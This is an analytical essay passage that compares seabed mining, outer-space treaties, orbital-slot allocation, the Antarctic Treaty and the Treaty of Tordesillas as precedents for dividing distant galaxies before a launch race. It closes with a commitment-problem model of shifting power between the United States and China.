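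Deep-seabed mining is a real example of the problem with a launch ban that lasts until everyone agrees to lift it. Members who would rather wait can keep talking because they lose little by waiting, and the company most eager to start has gone elsewhere.

### The American route

Near the end of a Council meeting in March 2025, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under American law. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, replied that mining without the Authority would violate international law. On 24 April, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to facilitate seabed mining under domestic law, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction (*Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The United States was again using the 1980 act, which Congress had meant as a stopgap.

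The regulator, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), published a rule on 21 January 2026 that lets a company apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit at the same time. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day. The Metals Company says in *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026) that it raised the proposed mining area from about 25,000 square kilometres to 65,000, with an estimated 619 million tonnes of wet nodules. The area is in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico.

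The Legal 500 notes that parts of this area overlap with sites the company's subsidiaries hold from the Authority. On 19 January, NORI applied to the Authority to extend its exploration contract, which would keep rivals off its site. Three days later, the same corporate group filed the American application, which sought permission to mine without the Authority.

By the spring, NOAA had found that the application met the requirements of the act. It also certified a separate application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres. Certification only allowed the environmental review to begin, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026), although the headline describes an approved licence. At least three other companies have applied to explore the same zone. On 30 September, conservation groups sued NOAA over one of its certifications. Center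 for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says the agency hadn't let the public see the relevant documents.

NOAA had still not ruled on the mining permit in early November. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expected a decision by mid-December.

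### What the Authority did about it

The Authority had no power over NOAA but some over NORI. In July 2025, the Council asked for information about contractors that might be breaking their obligations. The following March, the Authority's expert commission singled out two for special attention. According to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), the inquiry was largely a response to The Metals Company's American plans.

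NORI sued and asked the seabed court to suspend the inquiry. In an interim order on 18 July 2026, summarised in ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), the judges declined to do so, but unanimously told the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions so that NORI could answer them properly. They have yet to decide the case itself.

Two days later, the Council extended NORI's contract. The International Seabed Authority's *Legal and Technical Commission concludes second part of 31st session* (2026) explains that the Authority's experts had recommended the extension because the company met the formal criteria. Several countries insisted that the extension implied nothing about the inquiry. Greenpeace had called the decision on the extension an opportunity to respond to unilateral mining, and said that data NORI collected under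 its contract had helped the American application.

The Council had some reason to be cautious. Cancelling contracts without a fair hearing would make every contractor less secure and might give more of them a reason to leave. But The Metals Company kept its claim under one system while it pursued a permit under the other, and by November 2026 it had faced few consequences from the Authority.

The members couldn't agree on a collective response to the United States either. At the end of July they discussed asking the court for an opinion on mining outside the convention. Russia supported the request and China supported it in principle, but others thought it was too early or disliked the proposed questions. The members postponed the matter until 2027. The American delegation told its critics that it had only announced applications, not approved any.

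### Which parts held

The ban on sovereignty claims has held for more than forty years. Even the American act of 1980 disclaims US sovereignty over the seabed and ownership of it, and treats mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing.

Contractors have also generally respected each other's sites, and companies have valued the Authority's protection. Lockheed Martin, which held American exploration licences from the 1980s, also used a British subsidiary to get a contract from the Authority in 2013. By 2025, however, The Metals Company was moving from the Authority's system towards American licensing.

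These successes are weaker evidence than they look. The earlier condition for waiting, q·s ≥ r, compares a party's promised share with what it could seize. As long as nobody could make money from nodules, r was close to zero and almost any treaty would have met the condition. It has become harder to meet only in the last few years, as companies have come closer to mining and governments have begun to worry about depending on rivals for metals.

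Now that mining is closer, the Authority's exclusive right to license it is under threat. About 80,000 square kilometres of the reserved areas overlap with applications made outside the treaty, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The head of the Enterprise, which still has no mine, complained to the Council about the overlap. If those applications succeed, areas that the Authority chose to reserve could go to someone who never agreed to the rule for dividing sites.

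So far, every member state has kept its promise not to license mining outside the Authority, but the United States never made that promise. A country outside an agreement has no share to lose by ignoring it, so the left side of the condition is zero and any profitable grab is tempting. An agreement on galaxies would have the same weakness if it left out one power able to launch probes, and its members might then decide that they had to race too.

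The case also shows that getting governments to sign may not be enough. The Metals Company is based in Canada, which belongs to the convention, but it could apply through a subsidiary in a country that doesn't. An agreement on probes would need to cover companies that moved their launches abroad.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The seabed is much easier to police than other galaxies. As of July 2026, the Authority had issued only 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). A mining ship has to stay above its site for long periods, so satellites can see it and other countries can send inspectors or a navy.

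The miner also has to bring its nodules ashore and sell the metal. Members of the convention must not recognise anyone's title to minerals taken outside its rules, so a buyer in Japan or Germany might hesitate. The Legal 500 warns that companies with American permits could face legal trouble under other countries' domestic laws. Settlers in another galaxy wouldn't need a port or a customer on Earth. An American court ruling against NOAA could also stop mining the next day, but no ruling could bring back a probe that had already been launched.

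In these respects, the seabed was easier to regulate than the galaxies would be to divide in advance, and its regime is still in difficulty. Other differences would make dividing the galaxies easier. Much of the argument over the mining code is about damage to living ecosystems, which would matter less for lifeless stars. The Authority also needs agreement among some 170 members, while an agreement to prevent a launch race needs only the few powers that could launch. And the United States could stay out of the convention for decades without losing much, because nodules were worth so little to it. It would have much more to lose from a race for the galaxies, and so would its rivals.

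## The Moon Agreement and the law on owning space resources

Governments banned national claims in space in 1967, and in 1979 they drafted a second treaty that postponed rules on mining until mining was about to become feasible. For the deep seabed, by contrast, they wrote detailed mining rules and later had to rewrite them.

Governments drew up the Outer Space Treaty at the United Nations. Article II forbids "national appropriation" of anything in space, whether by declaring sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other method. The treaty sets no outer boundary, so the ban applies to Andromeda as much as to the Moon, and any plan to divide the galaxies has to deal with it first. Secure World Foundation (2025), which works on space policy, counted 116 parties, and every major space power is among them.

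### What the ban covers

Lawyers disagree about whether a miner can own material that has been dug up in space. Those who think so often compare mining to fishing, because people can own the fish they catch on the high seas even though nobody owns the seas themselves. They also cite Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes space free for all states to use, and argue that it is hard to use ice without consuming it.

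Russia disagrees. In April 2026 its delegate told the legal subcommittee of the UN's space committee that national laws violate Article II if they let companies appropriate space resources, according to the transcript in the United Nations document *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The article's wording gives this view some support, because a ban on appropriation by "use" would achieve little if a company could take an asteroid apart and own every piece.

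The comparison with fish also gets weaker as the amount taken grows. A company that scoops up some lunar soil leaves plenty for everyone else. If it surrounded a star with solar collectors, it could claim to own only the energy and not the star, but nobody else would get any of the light.

Private ownership is a separate dispute because Article II mentions only "national" appropriation. Some people infer that individuals may therefore own territory in space. The usual reply is that property needs a government to recognise and enforce it, and that a government which did so would be appropriating the territory indirectly. In 2001, after NASA landed a spacecraft on the asteroid Eros, an American named Gregory Nemitz, who claimed to own it, billed the agency $20 for parking. NASA refused to pay, and a court dismissed his lawsuit because he couldn't show any legal right to Eros. The sellable claims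 in *AI 2040* would have the same problem unless governments first changed the law.

### Would a division break the treaty?

A treaty that gave the United States and China half the sky each would, on a strict reading, violate Article II. The article bars each country from claiming a galaxy and makes no exception for joint claims. Article I also guarantees all states free access to all areas of celestial bodies, which exclusive halves would deny to everyone else. O'Brien (2021), in *Exclusion or Sharing?*, argues that Article II makes outer space a common-pool resource in law, the economists' term for things like fisheries, which many people can use and each user depletes. On this view, governments could regulate how everyone uses the galaxies but couldn't grant anyone exclusive ownership of them.

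A looser reading emphasizes the word "national". If all states together assigned rights to use the galaxies, no country would be taking anything on its own authority. An international body could issue long-term permits without giving anyone title to a star, much as the International Seabed Authority does with mining sites.

To avoid the question of ownership, the United States could instead promise to send no probes into one half of the sky, and China could promise the same for the other half. Promising to stay away from a galaxy doesn't claim ownership of anything, and no treaty requires a country to send probes there. These promises would remove most of the reason to race as long as only those two countries could launch. But a treaty doesn't bind countries that haven't joined it, so India, for example, could still send a probe anywhere.

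Whether a division breaks present law therefore depends on its terms. Promises of restraint seem compatible with Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. The legality of permits from an international body is arguable, especially if they exclude everyone else for billions of years. Outright ownership, by states or individuals, would almost certainly need an amendment or a new treaty.

Amending the Outer Space Treaty or writing a new treaty would not be simple, because either would bind only the countries that accepted it. Under Article XV, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties (59 of 116) accept it. The other countries would keep their rights under the old text, including free access to every galaxy that the majority had given away.

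Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty lets any party withdraw on one year's notice. A government that needed two years to build its probes could give notice halfway through, and by launch day the treaty would no longer stop it from claiming whatever the probes reached. Some lawyers think the treaty's ban on claiming territory in space has become customary law, which binds countries whether or not they belong to the treaty. If so, other governments would have grounds to object, but they would still need some way to stop the launch.

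### A promise to negotiate later

The second treaty is the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, usually known as the Moon Agreement. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. It bars any state, organisation or person from owning any part of the surface, the ground beneath it, or resources still in place. The parties also undertake to set up an international regime to govern the exploitation of these resources when exploitation "is about to become feasible".

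Under Article 11, the regime should make the development of resources orderly and safe, manage them rationally, expand opportunities to use them, and share the benefits equitably among the parties. When dividing these benefits, the parties must give special consideration to developing countries and to countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon. These two groups will usually want very different shares, and the article does not specify how to weigh their claims.

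It is also unclear what miners may do before the regime exists. The agreement contains no explicit moratorium on mining and bans ownership only of resources "in place", so some people think a company could already own what it removed. Others think this would make the promised regime pointless, because the best deposits might be gone before anyone agreed how to share them.

Postponing the division had an advantage, because negotiators in 1979 didn't know what the Moon contained or what mining it would cost. Much of the seabed negotiators' detailed work was undone within twelve years. The clause resembles the if-then agreements proposed today, but it commits governments to much less, because its trigger only obliges them to start bargaining.

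By then, they will know who is ahead. Suppose two powers are evenly matched now, but one of them will have pulled far enough ahead by the trigger date to demand a share of 0.8, leaving 0.2 for the other. Neither knows which it will be. On average each can expect 0.5, the same as if they divided everything equally today. But if value follows the square root of a share, as in the earlier examples, the gamble is worth

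½√0.8 + ½√0.2 ≈ 0.67

and a guaranteed half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. Each power would therefore accept any guaranteed share above 0.45 in preference to waiting. A power with linear values would be indifferent between waiting and taking half, but it would still have a strong reason to make sure that it was the one ahead. The difference between leading and trailing at the trigger date is 0.6 of everything there is to divide.

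The parties would also have to agree on when exploitation was about to become feasible, because Article 11 provides no test. The leading country could say that mining was still experimental until it had taken what it wanted. Under Article 18, a third of the parties (currently six) can request a conference to review the agreement and consider setting up the regime, and the conference goes ahead if a majority (currently nine) agree. But a conference can't compel anyone to agree on shares, and the countries closest to mining the Moon wouldn't be bound by the result unless they joined.

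The Moon Agreement applies only within the Solar System, so even a perfect regime under Article 11 would leave every other star unassigned. This gap matters less because, in Sandberg's model, the side with more resources at home can build faster probes and take the distant galaxies. If governments shared the asteroids and planets fairly, they would therefore also limit how far one side could pull ahead before launch.

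### Why the leading powers stayed out

The United States helped negotiate the Moon Agreement but never signed it. The L5 Society, a group of space settlement enthusiasts, campaigned against it in 1979 and 1980. It hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who had worked on the seabed talks, to lobby Congress. The group feared that "common heritage" would give a majority of the world's governments control over industry and settlements in space. This fear was plausible because the seabed negotiators were then discussing an international mining company and compulsory sales of technology. Senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee also opposed the agreement.

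*The Artemis Accords* (2020), an opinion piece in Modern Diplomacy, attributes the Moon Agreement's low membership to its missing regime. Some states fear they would lose sovereignty by joining, and mining companies fear their profits would be taxed to pay less developed countries. Nobody can reassure them because the terms don't exist yet. The terms of the seabed convention also put industrial countries off, but those countries could at least read them.

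Better drafting might not have been enough, though. The Soviet Union had no private mining companies to protect, and it didn't join the Moon Agreement either. A country that expects to reach the Moon first has little to gain by promising to share it, especially when it can wait to see what other countries offer.

The agreement needed five ratifications. It got the fifth in June 1984 and entered into force a month later. The United Nations lists 17 parties, including Australia, Mexico, the Netherlands, Pakistan and Türkiye. France and India signed but never ratified. The United States, Russia and China, the only three countries that have launched people into space, have not joined.

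Saudi Arabia is the only country to have left the Moon Agreement. It joined in 2012, gave notice on 5 January 2023, and ceased to be a party exactly a year later. Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* notes that the country gave no reason. Saudi Arabia had signed the American-led Artemis Accords in July 2022, and Middle East Space Monitor's *Saudi Arabia's Moon Ambitions* describes its plans for the Moon as serious. It may have wanted to avoid conflicting commitments, but Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands have signed the Accords and remain parties to the Agreement.

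### Owning whatever you extract

While the Moon Agreement stalled, several countries passed their own laws. In 2015 the US Congress gave American citizens and companies the right to own, use and sell resources they extract in space, subject to the country's treaty obligations. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, followed by the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Daily Tribune's *UN official tackles space law challenges at UP* (2026) reports a lecture in which a UN official named Hoffman added Brazil to the list. She described Luxembourg's law as that country's own interpretation of the treaty's ban on appropriation.

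The American law disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body, as the seabed act of 1980 does for the ocean floor. Its definition of a space resource covers any non-living material in outer space, so the law as written already gives an American company the right to own metal it mines in the Andromeda galaxy.

These laws give ownership of a resource to whoever extracts it, so they reward getting there first. They do little to settle ownership between countries, because an American title to lunar ice doesn't bind a Chinese court. If several powers took the same approach to other stars, each would recognise its own companies' claims and have a reason to help them arrive sooner.

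The United States has sought wider support for its reading through the Artemis Accords, which it launched with seven other countries in 2020. The signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". According to International Business Times Australia's *Who Owns the Moon?*, the accords are non-binding and allow "safety zones" around operations on the Moon to keep countries from interfering with each other. Critics say this effectively lets countries claim lunar resources against the spirit of the 1967 treaty. Although a safety zone isn't a claim of ownership, it could serve as one if the first arrival put it around the only good deposit. Hoffman warned that the areas where countries plan to work on the Moon are limited in size.

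Membership in the accords has grown quickly. The American delegation counted 61 signatories in April 2026, and MeteoWeb's *Spazio* (2026) reported that Vietnam became the 78th that October. This shows that governments will readily endorse shared rules for space. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept a division, since signing doesn't require anyone to give up a share of anything. NASA (2026) lists commitments to explore peacefully, help people in danger, make scientific data accessible and protect historic sites, and these commitments require very little of most signatories.

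### The talks at the UN

A working group of the UN space committee is trying to bring the different sides together on space resources and hopes to agree on a set of recommended principles by 2027. According to the UN space office's page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the full committee would have to approve the principles by consensus, and the General Assembly might then adopt them as a resolution.

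Progress has been slow. In the draft that the chair and vice-chair circulated after the group's meetings in May 2025, blue text marks additions that members had proposed but not yet discussed in detail (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025, *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles*). By October, one proposed principle repeated the Artemis wording that extraction isn't inherently national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that members still had no common understanding of this principle. Square brackets marked rival versions, including one that would make the statement subject to other principles.

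In April 2026 the chair reported that members had gone through the preamble, definitions and principles in order, according to the United Nations transcript of a later meeting. The group asked for a consolidated draft by early September and planned up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, before the next annual session.

At the same session in April, the American delegation said the world needs no more legally binding agreements on the fundamental questions about space. It spoke of four core treaties, leaving out the Moon Agreement, and Canada did the same. The Netherlands urged everyone to join all five treaties. Greece suggested learning from the regimes for the seabed, radio frequencies and Antarctica. China said that interpreting the treaties affects every party and should happen through the UN committee.

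The committee works by consensus, so any one of its 110 members can block the principles. Even if they all agree, the principles will only be a recommendation on how to use space resources, and the group may leave some subjects for later, including the sharing of benefits.

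## Orbital slots, Antarctica and the Treaty of Tordesillas

The closest precedent for dividing the galaxies in advance is a plan for satellite positions, in which governments reserved a position for every country and left others to whoever filed first. In Antarctica, governments froze their territorial claims instead. In 1494, Spain and Portugal divided lands, most of which neither had seen. This section compares who took part in each agreement, what they settled, and what happened once somebody could use the positions or land.

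### First come, first served in orbit

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above one spot and a dish on the ground can point at it without moving. Satellites that use the same frequencies must be spaced apart to avoid interfering with each other. Van Fossen (1999), in *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture*, uses a spacing of two degrees, which leaves room for 180 such satellites.

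The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio, keeps a register of who may use which orbital position and frequencies. A government files its plans and negotiates with any government whose satellites or earlier filings it might interfere with. ITU then records its frequencies, and governments that file later must avoid interfering with them. According to ITU's guide to the rules, a government has seven years from its first filing to bring a satellite into use. Since 2012, bringing a satellite into use has meant keeping a working satellite in position for 90 days.

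The system works well if governments file only for what they need. But filing was once free, and according to GlobaLex's *"Paper Satellites" and the Free Use of Outer Space*, there was no penalty for failing to launch. Governments therefore filed for "paper satellites" that they might never build, to keep a position for later or lease it to someone else. Oberst (2002), in *Equitable Access To Space*, described so many of these filings that ITU had failed to keep up. In 2009 ITU began a survey to find out how many of the satellites on file had been launched.

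Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, became the best-known case. In 1990 it filed for 16 positions, almost 9% of the world's total. The idea came from Mats Nilson, an American who had been chief strategic planner at Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. He had noticed that Intelsat wasn't claiming positions over Asia and the Pacific. He helped set up a company, Tongasat, with the king's daughter as its largest shareholder. Tongasat hoped to rent out each position for about $2 million a year.

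Five members of Intelsat protested that Tonga was hoarding positions to lease them at a profit. In 1991 Tonga gave up ten of the 16, but it soon added three more, which made it the sixth-largest claimant. According to Van Fossen, Tongasat leased positions to Rimsat, an Indiana company with access to cheap Russian satellites. One of these satellites began commercial service from a Tongan position in September 1993, at lower prices than the established operators charged. So Tonga's filings were speculative, but some led to working satellites.

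The time limit discourages hoarding, but it also gives governments a reason to put something in orbit just to keep their slots. In 2003 Tonga moved an old satellite to one of its slots. Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) reported that sceptics could see the satellite as a mere placeholder. A similar rule for galaxies would reward parties for launching crude probes early.

Others have copied Tonga. Connectivity Business News reported that a Cypriot company had acquired rights at 19 positions through its government, with one satellite operator as its first customer. In October 2023, SpaceX filed for 29,988 satellites through Tonga (de Selding, 2023, *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network, using Kingdom of Tonga as regulatory home*). The satellites would fly in low orbits, where the ITU has no plan reserving a share for each country.

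### A reserved place for every country

Poorer countries feared that the good positions would be gone before they could afford a satellite. In 1976 eight equatorial countries met in Bogotá, and at least seven of them claimed the stretch of geostationary orbit above their land as their territory. (Denver Journal of International Law & Policy's *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit* lists Brazil only as an observer.) To get around the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national claims, they argued that this orbit wasn't part of space because it depends on the Earth's gravity, though the same reasoning would also exclude the Moon's orbit. Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study, notes that the declaring countries left the stretches above the open sea as the common heritage of mankind.

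No equatorial country could stop anyone from placing a satellite overhead, and Oberst says the declaration was not taken seriously. At a 2015 ITU conference, 17 countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, were still replying to Colombia that they could not recognise such claims.

Developing countries did better when they asked for a guaranteed share. In 1979 an ITU conference called for a new meeting to "guarantee in practice for all countries equitable access" to the orbit. That meeting finished in 1988 with a plan known as Appendix 30B, which gives each country an orbital position and 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction for a satellite that covers its own territory. A country can use its share whenever it likes, with no seven-year limit. Separate plans do much the same for satellite television, but many other frequencies remain open to whoever files first.

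Few countries have taken up their 1988 shares. A report by ITU (2023) lists about 230 national entries for each of two groups of frequencies, more than the number of countries because some have extra entries for distant territories. Governments had converted 9 entries (about 4%) in the lower group and 15 (about 6%) in the higher one into the specific assignments required before use. A converted entry doesn't prove that a satellite is using it.

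The plan also lets countries add satellites beyond their reserved shares, as long as they protect other countries' shares. The report lists 45 networks in the lower frequencies and 126 in the higher ones, including the converted shares. Russia had 17 of the higher-frequency networks in its own name, and France had 16, plus 12 it had filed for the European operator Eutelsat. The countries best able to launch have therefore made far more use of these frequencies than the countries the plan was meant to protect.

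One reason is that the reserved shares aren't very useful. They are designed for dishes 2.7 to 5.5 metres across, much larger than most customers now use. In 2019, governments created a special procedure for countries that want a more modern system than their original share allows. ITU's *Reports Called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) says the ITU had received no requests under the current version of this procedure.

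Reserved positions are also less useful because they can serve only national territory. Tonga leased out positions that could link Asia with America, but by 2023 it still hadn't converted its reserved position, which could serve only Tonga. If an agreement gave every small country a few galaxies but no right to use a bigger country's probes, those galaxies might be about as little use as Tonga's reserved position.

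Some shares have also lost quality while nobody was using them. When a government proposed an extra satellite, ITU's rules could treat another country's silence as consent to interference. The plan aims for a signal more than 100 times as strong as the interference. By 2023, if Malawi had used its share in the higher frequencies, interference from the recorded networks could have been about eight times as strong as the signal in part of the country. Most shares were much less affected. In 2023 governments tightened the rule on silence and let countries restore damaged shares, which two countries had done by March 2025. To protect its share, a country without satellites had to keep checking other countries' filings, and nobody on Earth could do the same for most galaxies.

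Countries that joined the ITU after 1988 had to ask for an orbital slot later. In 2025, seven members, including Estonia and Eritrea, still had none. According to the 2023 report, finding slots for them is getting harder because there are more satellites.

The philosopher James Schwartz has suggested a similar system for mining the Moon and asteroids, in which states would hold transferable rights. In *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, Ternier objects that this could reinforce national appropriation of resources that ought to belong to everyone. She tends to prefer the seabed model.

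### Freezing Antarctica

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them later.

Article IV made it possible for all of them to sign. By joining, a country neither gives up its own claim nor recognises anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no party may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing anyone does in Antarctica counts for or against a claim.

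The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims removes the legal reward for going first. A country that has built ten research stations since the treaty took effect has no better title to territory than it had before. Governments haven't entirely trusted the freeze to last, though. In the late 1970s Argentina flew a pregnant woman to one of its bases, where she gave birth to the first person known to have been born on the continent. A similar rule for galaxies might matter even less to settlers, because a party whose probes already held a galaxy wouldn't need title to it.

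The Antarctic Treaty contains no rule on mining. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, the member governments decided to agree on one before anyone found deposits worth mining, and they asked companies to hold off in the meantime. In 1988 they adopted a minerals convention that would have regulated mining without deciding who owned the land. A commission would have had to agree by consensus to open any area to exploration. A smaller committee, with seats for the countries that claimed the area and for the two superpowers, would then have licensed companies to work there.

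The convention could take effect only if all seven claimants ratified it, and in 1989 Australia and France announced that they would not. An Argentine supply ship had just spilled fuel off the Antarctic coast, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled far more oil in Alaska. The spills turned many voters against mining in Antarctica. Some Australian ministers also disliked giving up control over minerals in territory their country claimed. No government ever ratified the convention.

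In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty's members signed a protocol that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. About three years earlier, they had finished a decade of work on a convention that would have allowed mining. The ban offers some encouragement to supporters of a launch ban, but a division of the galaxies that needed every major party's ratification could fail as the convention did.

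The mining ban has no fixed expiry date for rivals to prepare for, although people often say it expires in 2048. From that year, any of the treaty's decision-making members can call a conference to review it. Lifting the ban would require the support of a majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that had decision-making status in 1991. All 26 would then have to ratify the change, and binding rules on mining would have to be in force. If an adopted change had not taken effect within three years, any party could leave the protocol on two years' notice.

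The mining ban has hardly been tested, because mining under kilometres of ice would cost far more than mining elsewhere. Fishing around Antarctica is profitable, and governments set catch limits for it under a separate convention adopted in 1980. Even so, boats illegally caught large amounts of toothfish in the 1990s. In 2024 the convention's members failed to renew a rule that spread the catch of krill, a small crustacean, over several areas. The next year the fleet reached the overall krill limit early and the fishery had to close.

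### The line of 1494

When Columbus returned from his first voyage, the Pope drew a line down the Atlantic and gave Spain the right to lands beyond it. Portugal wanted the line farther west. In June 1494, the two crowns agreed at Tordesillas to put it 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, with Portugal getting the lands to the east and Spain those to the west. A crew that found land on the other crown's side was supposed to hand it over.

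The Treaty of Tordesillas gave Spanish ships a right of passage through Portugal's side of the ocean, because they had to cross it to reach their own. Anyone with a claim to a distant galaxy might similarly need the right to stop in other claimants' territory on the way.

The Treaty of Tordesillas was easier to agree on because Portugal and Spain wanted different things. Portugal cared most about the route around Africa to India, and Spain about the lands Columbus had found. Each got what it wanted, and Portugal also got the eastern part of Brazil, which its ships reached in 1500. The two countries had been at war in the 1470s, but the treaty let them explore without fighting over every new coast.

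Spain and Portugal couldn't locate the Tordesillas line very well. The treaty didn't say which of the Cape Verde Islands to measure from, and sailors had no reliable way to find their longitude. The crowns had planned a joint expedition to mark the boundary but never sent it.

Spain and Portugal also hadn't agreed in the Treaty of Tordesillas where the line ran on the other side of the world. This began to matter when Portuguese ships reached the Moluccas, the islands in present-day Indonesia where cloves grew, and a Spanish expedition arrived from the opposite direction in 1521. Experts from both countries met in 1524, and each side concluded that the islands belonged to its own country. In the Treaty of Zaragoza in 1529, Spain sold its claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats, and the two countries set a second boundary east of the islands. Modern measurements show that the Moluccas were on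 the Portuguese side of the original line, so Portugal paid for islands it already owned under the Treaty of Tordesillas.

Spain later settled the Philippines, which were on Portugal's side of the second boundary. Portuguese ships blockaded the settlers in 1568 but failed to remove them.

Other European powers had not agreed to the treaty. King Francis I of France supposedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world. French settlers built a colony at Rio de Janeiro in 1555. The Dutch took over much of the spice trade in the Moluccas and held part of Brazil for 24 years, while England founded colonies in North America. Spain and Portugal could sometimes drive these rivals out, but the treaty itself gave the rivals no reason to stay away.

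The Treaty of Tordesillas spared Spain and Portugal a war over who would conquer the Americas, but it also ignored the tens of millions of people who already lived there. An agreement among people on Earth to divide the reachable universe could be just as bad for any inhabitants it has, though nobody knows whether there are any.

In South America, Portuguese settlers moved far beyond the line. Spain and Portugal shared a king from 1580 to 1640, so neither had much reason to stop them. In the Treaty of Madrid of 1750, the two crowns dropped the old boundaries and mostly let each side keep what it occupied. Portugal kept a large part of the Amazon and Spain kept the Philippines. The treaty also required nearly 30,000 Guaraní people to leave seven mission towns, and many of them fought rather than go. The crowns cancelled the treaty in 1761, but another in 1777 again gave Portugal most of the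 land its settlers had taken.

The division therefore lasted 256 years on paper, and in the end it rewarded the people who had ignored it.

### What a reservation or a freeze would do to a launch race

The satellite plan shows that governments can reserve shares without stopping a race for everything else. Suppose two powers would each get half of the reachable universe if they launched together, but either could get 90% of any unreserved part with a surprise launch. If nothing is reserved, launching first gains a power an extra 40% of the total, or 8 billion galaxies by Ord's count. If 90% is reserved in equal shares, and both sides respect this, the gain falls to 4%, or 800 million galaxies, which might still be worth racing for.

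Satellite operators also have a reason to respect each other's positions that settlers might lack. An operator that moves into an occupied position and uses the same frequencies will jam its own signal as well as its neighbour's. The ITU cannot remove a satellite, so it relies heavily on this deterrent. A probe that arrived first in someone else's galaxy could simply start using its stars.

The Antarctic freeze, like the seabed treaty in its early decades, has lasted while r, the share a party could seize, was close to zero. The Antarctic members had about 30 years between their first treaty and the mining ban, and nobody was ready to mine even then. If AI speeds up progress as much as some people expect, governments might have far less time to strengthen a launch ban.

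Spain and Portugal had much less time, and an agreement between the two leading explorers was enough to prevent a clash for a while. The United States and China could probably do the same if nobody else could launch probes for a long time. But the French and Dutch needed only ships to ignore the line of 1494, and shipbuilding spread quickly. Before each new country could launch, the United States and China would have to either bring it in by offering it part of what they had already given themselves or find some way to stop it.

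## Can a division survive a change in power before launch?

Two evenly matched powers could agree today to take half of the reachable universe each. If one is much stronger by the time probes are ready, it may demand more than half. The other can foresee this, so it has a reason to act while it is still strong, even though both would rather keep the original deal.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the classic account. A declining country may start a war even if it doesn't fear an attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival has grown. The rival would like to promise moderation, but both know it will have no reason to keep that promise later. In Fearon's model, this happens even when the two sides understand each other perfectly and both want to avoid a war.

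Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. He doesn't claim that Germany's fear caused the First World War by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but the fear made them more willing to risk a war.

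Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that several kinds of bargaining breakdown share a condition, which is that power shifts by more from one period to the next than the parties would save by not fighting. In his model, the parties share an income in every period, so a country that declines slowly can be compensated along the way. Distant galaxies will yield no income before launch, so if the parties have to wait ten years, the outcome depends on the total shift in power over that time, however gradual it is.

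### Nine times larger in ten years

In Scott Alexander's growth example from Astral Codex Ten, America's economy multiplies by 2.5 each year while China's doubles, so the ratio of America's economy to China's grows by 25% a year. If they start equal, America's economy is about 9.3 times as large after ten years (1.25¹⁰).

Suppose America and China sign an agreement to take half each, and each side's chance of winning a race equals its share of their combined economy. Racing reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, as before, and a surprise launch gives no advantage. America keeps the agreement only while q·s ≥ r, where s is its promised half, r is what it could expect to take by racing, and q is the probability it assigns to China honouring the deal.

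| Years after signing | America's size relative to China | America's chance of winning | What America could take (r) | Trust America needs (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.51 | No level is enough |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.75 | 0.65 | No level is enough |
| 10 | 9.3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | No level is enough |

After two years, America would do better by breaking the agreement even if it trusted China completely. If the value it placed on a share rose with the square root of the share's size, the race were winner-take-all and there were no racing costs, America would still prefer keeping its half to racing for almost four years.

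China's position is worse. If it waits ten years and the two sides bargain again, America will accept no less than about 0.8, which leaves China 0.2 at most. China could expect 0.4 by racing at the start. With these numbers, it should act immediately if it expects to wait about four years or more. The probes don't exist yet, so China can't launch them, but it could begin a secret crash programme, sabotage American factories or go to war.

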